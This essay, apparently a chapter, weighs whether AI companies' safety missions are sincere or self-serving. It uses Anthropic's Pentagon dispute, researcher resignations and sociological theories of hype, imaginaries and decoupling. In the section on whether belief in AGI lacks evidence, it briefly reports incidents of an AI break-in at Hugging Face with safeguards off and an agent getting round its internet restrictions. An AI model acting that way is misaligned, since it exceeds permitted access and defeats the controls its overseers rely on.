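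### The dispute with the Pentagon

What people give up is better evidence of their motives than what they say. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, even though it risked losing a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors as well.

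The refusal was a costly signal, much like giving up the hypothetical contract in the earlier calculation, especially because the government could hurt Anthropic in many other ways.

Anthropic seems to have lost less in the end than it first appeared. In March a court temporarily halted the designation. Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* observed that the fight had let Anthropic present itself as the more moral company, "almost the anti-war AI company", although the military was using its technology in a war. In *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, Mowshowitz recounts that by the end of September Trump was calling Amodei "fantastic" after a private dinner, but he expects the relationship to change several more times within a year.

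But Anthropic's motive should be judged by what it expected to lose when it refused. It couldn't have known in February that a judge would help or that the president would change his mind. It could have guessed that many customers and recruits would admire a refusal, and that some of its own staff might leave if it gave in. A shrewd company with idealistic employees might therefore have done the same. The refusal is still better evidence than any number of essays that Anthropic will sometimes put a principle before a customer.

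That principle was about how the military may use a finished model. Anthropic could hold to it firmly and still be wrong that its presence at the frontier lowers the risk of extinction.

### Resignations

People who resign provide a different kind of evidence, because they act against both their employer and their own financial interests. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

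Alexander says that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, makes light of the resignation because Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Karpf expects Coxon to have another well-paid job in AI safety soon. Both points make the sacrifice somewhat smaller. Someone who leaves after four months gives up shares he hoped to earn rather than shares he already owns, and a famous resignation can help a career. Still, quitting Anthropic just before it sold shares to the public is unlikely to have been his most profitable option.

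Others gave up more definite sums or had less obvious careers to go to. Alexander writes that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though this could have cost him $2 million. Robert O'Callahan, who was working at Google DeepMind on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, resigned in the autumn of 2026 because he thought AI was already advancing too fast. David Robinson then resigned in October, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*.

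These resignations are good evidence that the worry is sincere and not just marketing. They also count against the employers' justification. Coxon knew Anthropic's case for building frontier AI, had strong financial reasons to accept it, and decided that it was wrong. The debunking argument doesn't apply to his conclusion in the usual way, because acting on it cost him money.

Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, had much the same information and a similar fear, but drew the opposite conclusion about his job. He was still working there when he publicly supported Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. His decision deserves slightly less weight because it suits him financially. But a large company will lose some employees over almost any controversial policy, and the ones who stay quietly don't make the news.

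### Whether anything would count against the cynics

Some cynics can explain away any event, just as critics say the companies do. The Hindustan Times treated OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack as a bid for favourable regulation. When members of Congress responded with a bill requiring developers to keep a way of shutting their systems down, the newspaper wrote that the strategy had worked "to an extent", though OpenAI would presumably have preferred no such law. If Congress had done nothing, a cynic could have said that OpenAI had successfully presented itself as responsible enough to be left alone.

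Critics also attribute calls to slow down to self-interest. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a theory that AI leaders want to "pace the frontier" because they would like to spend less on a race nobody can win. If critics also blame greed when a company speeds up, they will find self-interest whatever it does. This is the same mistake as treating a company's warnings as marketing and its silence as a cover-up.

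Cynics can avoid the problem by making a specific prediction. If the warnings are a marketing campaign, companies should be glad when their researchers talk to journalists about extinction. But Mowshowitz reports that most of the people recently interviewed by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had already left the companies. He says current employees face cultural pressure to stay silent and sometimes lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. This counts against a company-wide campaign, but it is weaker evidence against a more careful one, since most companies that advertise also want to control who speaks for them.

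The regulation theory would be easier to test if its supporters said in advance which laws they expect each company to support. Otherwise they can decide whether a law favours a company by looking at whether the company backed it. OpenAI's and Google's signatures on the open-weight letter are some evidence against the theory, while a campaign by either company for a ban would support it. Internal documents would be better evidence. A memo about timing a safety warning to help a fundraising round would support Thickstun's reading more than another warning would, and years of private messages expressing the same fears as the public ones would be strong evidence against that reading.

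## Sociological accounts of the mission

Sociologists who study technology usually ask what an AI company's mission does for the company, whether or not the mission is true or anybody sincerely believes in it. A country's founding story can persuade people to pay taxes and fight in wars even if historians doubt much of it. An AI company's mission may likewise attract staff and investors, give its leaders authority to speak about everybody's future, and make other futures hard to imagine.

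### Promises that help to fulfil themselves

The sociology of expectations studies how predictions about a technology change what people do now. A promising technology attracts money, talent and official support, which make the promise more likely to come true. Suppose a new kind of battery has a 10% chance of working within ten years if investors ignore it and a 40% chance if they fund it, and they will fund it only if they think the chance is at least 25%. An expert who tells them either 10% or 40% will be right, because they will ignore the battery in the first case and fund it in the second.

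OpenAI, for example, launched with a funding figure chosen for its effect. In an email published by OpenAI (2024), Elon Musk responded to a plan to raise $100 million by calling for a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, roughly a seventh of the announced sum. The announcement may still have worked, since a new laboratory trying to hire people away from Google had to look as if it would last.

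However, a promise can help bring about only what money and effort can achieve. More chips and researchers make powerful AI more likely, but they don't by themselves make it safe or spread its benefits. Expectations may therefore help OpenAI build AGI without helping it ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

A sociotechnical imaginary is broader than a promise. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who introduced the term in 2009, define sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. They developed the concept by comparing countries. For example, the American government promoted nuclear power as "Atoms for Peace", while South Korea presented it as part of national development.

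One person's vision of the future becomes an imaginary only when other people share it and an institution keeps repeating it in public. Once it is well established, people stop noticing that it is only one possibility. A town planner in 1960 who assumed that every family would soon own a car might never have considered trams, even to argue against them.

### Barkett's study of two essays

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies this idea to AI companies in the most detail. It compares the essays about AI's benefits that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei published in the autumn of 2024. Altman's has about 1,000 words and Amodei's about 10,000. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording, framing and omissions give somebody authority, and did no counting or statistics. Barkett examined each essay separately, then looked for what they had in common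 despite their different styles.

The two companies compete and say different things about risk, so their leaders have reasons to sound different. Barkett argues that if the leaders still write in the same way, their shared position probably explains more than their personalities do. The study finds four moves that the leaders share in their writing.

| Move | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Disowning prophecy while prophesying | Concedes that it won't be "an entirely positive story", then returns at once to the "tremendous" upside | Criticises AI leaders who talk like a prophet "leading their people to salvation", then predicts the defeat of most diseases |
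| Presenting AGI as inevitable | Makes the "Intelligence Age" the next step after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages | Writes that AI will speed humanity towards democracy and the rule of law, where it "was already headed" |
| Conceding risks without changing the conclusion | Admits that jobs will change but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" | Lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve but still predicts decades of progress within years |
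| Implying that the firm is indispensable | Writes "we" for humanity and for AI developers without marking the difference | Mentions Anthropic only twice, but describes a future that depends on what it builds |

Barkett's best example of language that makes AGI seem inevitable is Altman's phrase "deep learning worked." It presents the result of years of decisions about what to fund and which methods to try as a plain fact, as if nobody had chosen anything.

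Barkett doesn't accuse either man of bad faith. Amodei explains at the start of his essay that he usually avoids talking about AI's benefits, partly because AI companies that do so can sound like propagandists. Barkett thinks Amodei is sincere, but that leading an AI company pulls a person towards writing like this anyway, which is why the title calls the imaginary "compulsory".

An economist might describe the essays as ordinary signals to investors and regulators. Barkett partly agrees, but argues that writing such an essay also helps to create the role its author then occupies, that of a steward of humanity's future. If the essays are only signals, governments might need only to require honest disclosure. If they help to create authority, Barkett thinks we also need public forums that treat the development of AI as a series of choices, and settings in which companies have to appear as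 businesses with interests of their own. A prospectus such as Anthropic's already partly provides such a setting.

### What would have counted against Barkett's finding

Barkett acknowledges that the study covers only two essays and offers no evidence about how readers received them. Barkett therefore calls the essays attempts to establish an imaginary and doesn't claim that they succeeded.

It is harder to say what Altman or Amodei could have written that would count against Barkett's finding. If Amodei had praised Anthropic throughout, he would have been read as claiming outright that his company was indispensable. He hardly mentioned it, and Barkett concludes that he implied the same thing. If he had left out his criticism of prophets, he would have been read as simply prophesying. Popper's complaint about Adler applies here too, because the theory can explain opposite observations.

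Barkett does offer one test for whether a concession is real. It should narrow later claims, introduce real alternatives, or still matter by the end of the essay. The test is sensible, but Amodei's essay arguably passes part of it. He gives the slowness of cells and clinical trials as his reason for not forecasting a hundredfold speed-up in biology, although Barkett fairly points out that he later calls an even larger one conceivable. Altman's entry in the first row of the table is also weak. He concedes a risk in a sentence that has nothing to do with prophecy, so only Amodei clearly makes the move in that row.

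An essay by the head of a frontier company would count against the finding if it described a good future achieved mostly through a public laboratory or narrow tools, or if it said what would make the company stop. Amodei's later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* partly meets this test, since it treats the speed of AI progress as something companies and governments can decide, but it doesn't address whether Anthropic should be building frontier AI at all.

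The study also lacks a comparison group. A fundraising letter from a cancer charity might disclaim hype, describe progress over a long period, admit some setbacks and imply that the charity is essential. If most hopeful writing about science does all four, finding them in two hopeful essays about AI is weak evidence about AI companies. Barkett writes that no other company is in quite the same position and calls this absence "itself informative", but the lack of a comparison can't support the theory.

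The two essays are also not independent, since Amodei worked at OpenAI for years and published his essay only weeks after Altman's. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain some of the resemblance.

The autumn 2026 poll in which most Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development suggests that the public can still imagine other futures, and that the imaginary has largely failed. Companies may have had more success with legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that their stories about AI made other ways of governing it look unworkable or even anti-American. Companies can influence the rules by persuading the committee that writes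 them, even without persuading the whole country, but testimony alone doesn't show that the senators believed these stories.

### Deep hype

Ordinary hype is usually short-lived, because within a few years everybody can see whether the product works. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that AGI is different, because its promises concern the transformation of civilisation at some undefined time and are therefore "nearly impossible to verify in the present". A company that promises AGI can always change its account of what AGI is for, so its failure would be less obvious than that of a company that promises better insulin.

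The paper identifies nine uncertainties that keep this going. Four are about what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capitalists benefit from this vagueness because investors with different hopes can back the same company. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest private funding round for a technology start-up, although researchers still disagreed about what it was trying to build.

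This is a good account of how a vague goal can raise money. It adds to the complaint about undefined terms by showing that a definition too vague for scientists may still work well for fundraising.

The evidence about dates fits the theory less well. Belsunces Gonçalves writes of an "ever-receding technological horizon", but the paper's own examples don't recede much. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In June 2025 his co-founder Demis Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030. If the date had stayed the same distance away, it would have moved by fourteen years, not two. Both men may be wrong, but their dates are close enough to check.

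The paper also assumes part of what it needs to show. It describes the feasibility of AGI as controversial, but later calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". It treats hopes of abundance and fears of extinction as contributing to the same hype, and it describes technology leaders as shaping the future to suit themselves both when they ask for regulation and when they oppose it. It is hard to think of anything the head of an AI company could say about AGI that the paper wouldn't count as deep hype.

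### Karen Hao's empires

The journalist Karen Hao, whose reporting on OpenAI's early scaling is some of the best evidence about the race, goes further in her book *Empire of AI*. She thinks AI companies resemble colonial empires. In an interview with Kuo, in *Why AI Companies Are ‘Modern-Day Empires’*, she listed five features that they share:

- they claim resources that aren't theirs, such as the data of people who never agreed to its use;
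- they exploit large amounts of labour;
- they control the production of knowledge, because they employ so many of the researchers;
- they present themselves as the good empire that must beat an evil one, often China;
- they claim a civilising mission to bring progress to everybody.

Hao spoke to OpenAI's leaders and scientists and to low-paid workers in several countries, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. In Kenya she met people who suffered psychological trauma from reading some of the worst material on the internet to help OpenAI build a filter. Another worker, Winnie, rated chatbot answers for a contractor. She sometimes waited months for a task and then worked for 22 hours without a break to earn money for her children. These interviews don't show how typical such conditions are, but they are direct evidence of harm, whether or not AGI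 ever arrives.

The comparison with empires has limits. Empires ruled by force, but people can refuse to use ChatGPT, though those whose writing helped train it had no such choice. A clothing company might also rely on badly paid workers and warn about foreign competition, so the first four features aren't unique to AI or empires.

The civilising mission is the most useful part of the comparison. Colonial governments sometimes built hospitals and railways that people needed, but they had no right to decide what was good for the people they ruled. Similarly, an AI company could cure several diseases and still have had no authority to risk everybody's future. This repeats the objection about consent and adds that a generous mission can make the people pursuing it less likely to notice that they haven't asked for consent.

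### Whether belief in AGI lacks evidence

Hao also divides believers in AGI into "boomers", who expect utopia, and "doomers", who expect devastation. She told Kuo in 2025 that there is "no evidentiary basis for either of their claims". She described models escaping from their servers or subverting human control as "completely theoretical risks".

Events in 2026 have made it hard to call the risk completely theoretical. Though a long way from a takeover, two incidents were early examples of the sort of behaviour that doomers had predicted: the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened with safeguards switched off, and a later case in which an agent got round its internet restrictions.

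The evidence that AI is approaching some definitions of AGI has also become stronger. The definition in OpenAI's Charter requires systems to be highly autonomous, and agents now carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic's February warning about automated AI research is further evidence, though the company has an interest in seeming advanced. The break-in is harder to dismiss because it embarrassed OpenAI and happened to a real company.

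Hao's argument is stronger on the promise of utopia. A system that can break into computers may not help cure cancer or end poverty, and Amodei has admitted that the industry's big promises are still unfulfilled. There is now good evidence that AI is becoming much more capable and some evidence that it is dangerous, but still little evidence that it will lead to the utopia Hao describes.

In her interview with Scientific American, Hao called AGI "a faith-based idea", but she also cited a survey in which roughly 75% of long-standing AI researchers outside industry thought we weren't on the path to it. She can't easily hold both positions, because if researchers' opinions count for or against AGI, then evidence can bear on it. And if up to a quarter of these researchers think we may be on the path, AGI isn't the "tiny possibility" she goes on to call it.

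### The ideologies behind AGI

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, has studied where the goal of AGI came from. She and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism (the wish to improve human beings through technology), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should be a central moral concern).

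Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much AGI research originated in the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think discriminatory attitudes from that movement remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also accuse these people of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents their paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

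The history is worth knowing because it reminds us that somebody chose this goal and that researchers could have chosen others. It can also help us notice old assumptions, such as the idea that intelligence is a single quantity by which we can rank people or machines. But a belief with shameful origins can still be true. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, yet we judge their methods by whether they work.

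It is also unfair to attribute all these ideas to everyone who is close to one of them. Globaia's summary of the paper notes that many people who work on AI are unaware of any connection to these ideologies. The ideologies also don't determine what a person thinks about building AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares, who belong to the same intellectual world, think building superintelligence would kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks slowing AI down is a form of murder.

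The charge of evading accountability is easier to test. One could look for cases in which a company responded to a specific complaint, such as one about biased software or badly paid workers, by talking about the future of humanity. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers work on well-defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures, advice that could be right even if their history of AGI were entirely wrong.

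### Keeping the purpose apart from the work

An older theory explains how an organisation can fall short of its stated purpose without anybody lying. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, observed that many organisations adopt policies, departments and goals because society expects them to. Doing so brings them trust and money, whether or not it improves their work. But following all the official rules would get in the way of the work, so organisations let what they do differ from what the rules say, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

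They thought it was most common where results are hard to measure. Hospitals promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and may prefer not to collect figures on cure rates. Schools can count graduates more easily than they can measure learning. Goals become "ambiguous or vacuous", and managers avoid inspections because they might reveal the gap.

The missions of AI companies, which have no deadlines or metrics, fit this description quite well. OpenAI's Superalignment team looks like a case of decoupling, if Fortune's sources are right that the company never provided the fifth of its computing power it had promised for the work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more closely connected to the company's work, since Anthropic developed some of its safeguards partly to comply with the policy.

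Also unlike schools, frontier AI companies make products whose results are easy to see. Customers and investors can tell how well a model writes software and how much money it earns, but nobody can see whether humanity is safer. We should therefore expect the products to respond quickly to competition and the mission to be less closely tied to daily decisions, even when employees sincerely believe in it.

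Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence and good faith of people in decoupled organisations is "in no way fraudulent", and may even be the best way to get them to work hard. They took no position on whether such organisations do more good or harm overall. Their theory makes the checkable prediction that these organisations try to keep inspection and evaluation to a minimum. The promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their offices count against this prediction if the evaluators turn out to have real access, but support it if they see only what the companies choose to show them.

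### An email about openness

An email from OpenAI's first weeks is a rare example of people privately discussing what a public principle is for. On 2 January 2016, Hassabis wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly, which Musk and Altman had been praising in interviews, wouldn't solve the safety problem and might "increase the risk to the world". He linked to a blog post by Scott Alexander that made the same case. The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it.

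Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, read the post and replied to Musk the same day. He accepted that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything could help someone unscrupulous. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In brackets, he added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered the email with "Yup".

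At the time, OpenAI's tax filings listed sharing its plans openly as part of its mission. The email shows that at least one of its leaders valued openness partly because it attracted staff, and expected to give it up later. A sociologist would normally have to infer that openness served this function. In 2024, OpenAI quoted the email to show that Musk had never expected it to publish everything. The main text of its post replaced the words about recruitment with an ellipsis, although a footnote cited the email.

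Sutskever also gave a safety reason for becoming less open and kept the aim that everyone should benefit, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the whole mission was a recruiting device. Researchers tend to want to publish, and a sincere laboratory would have had the same reason to let them. But the recruits presumably didn't know that openness was temporary, and some might have chosen differently if they had.

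### The comparison with religion

Hao calls the movements around AGI "quasi-religious" and says she finds it hard to tell whether Altman shares their beliefs or just finds them useful. In an interview reported by Michigan Public's *AI development is driving economic inequality, says tech critic Karen Hao* (2026), she compared the leaders of AI companies to missionaries. Amodei also used the word "quasi-religious" when he criticised the way some of his peers talk.

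There are similarities. Some people in AI expect a transformation that will either end death and poverty or destroy the world, and they believe that the few who understand this have a special duty. That may explain why they work so hard and why outsiders find them strange, but it doesn't show that they lack evidence. The people who eradicated smallpox also believed that they could end an ancient evil.

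The comparison can also be unfair to religion, since people often use it as a polite way to call someone irrational. Many religious people think carefully about evidence, and some of the strongest criticism of AI companies in 2026 came from Pope Leo XIV, who warned that AI risked becoming a new form of colonialism. When Hao heard that a co-founder of Anthropic would attend the announcement of the Pope's document, she suspected that the company wanted to capture the Church. But she thought the document was "deeply critical of companies like Anthropic", which suggests that any such attempt failed.

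People who make this comparison sometimes cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, who predicted that a great flood would come in 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, the group believed more strongly and began looking for converts. One might infer from this that if AGI doesn't arrive when predicted, its believers will become more fervent.

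That would be a poor use of the evidence. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues that nearly the opposite happened: Martin took back her prediction, the group broke up, and its efforts to win converts stopped. Kelly also accuses the researchers of inventing psychic messages and secretly manipulating the group. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had "precipitated" the climax of the story. Later studies of other failed prophecies generally didn't find the same effect, according to a passage from Kelly quoted by Skeptophilia.

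*Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a report in The Debrief noting that not everyone agrees this overturns the book completely. But it is no longer safe to treat the story as established. A participant in the forum discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* noted that the challenge to the book also affects Yudkowsky's essay on how groups react to failed beliefs, which relied on it. The same participant observed that, on Kelly's account, Festinger and his colleagues were the ones who made a dramatic prediction that failed.

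When AI fell short of expectations in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, many funders lost interest and researchers moved to other subjects. Something similar could happen again if progress stopped, and it would show that most of the industry's supporters had wanted results.

### What a belief does and whether it is true

The main reply to all these accounts is that showing how a belief benefits an institution doesn't show that the belief is false. The discovery that germs cause disease gave doctors enormous authority, brought money to hospitals and laboratories, and made older explanations of illness hard to take seriously. A sociologist could describe all this accurately without casting doubt on whether germs cause disease. Arguments from individual bias have the same limit, since a belief can be true even if the person who holds it profits from it.

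Barkett agrees, writing that the point "is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong about what AGI will mean", but that their visions are no substitute for wider public discussion. Belsunces Gonçalves and Hao are less careful, because their arguments depend on AGI being infeasible or unsupported by evidence. Showing that would require studying AI systems rather than essays and investors.

These accounts extend the earlier point about developers' confidence to everyone who has followed them. If the mission would attract money and talent whether or not it were true, then the decisions of thousands of clever people to join AI companies, and of investors to fund those companies, are weak evidence for it.

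The reply is also weaker for a belief that can make itself true, like the forecast about the battery. People who invest because they expect powerful AI help to bring it about, so it would be odd for them to justify the investment by saying that powerful AI was coming anyway. A developer who relies on that premise would have to show that it would have arrived at about the same time even if fewer people had believed it was coming.
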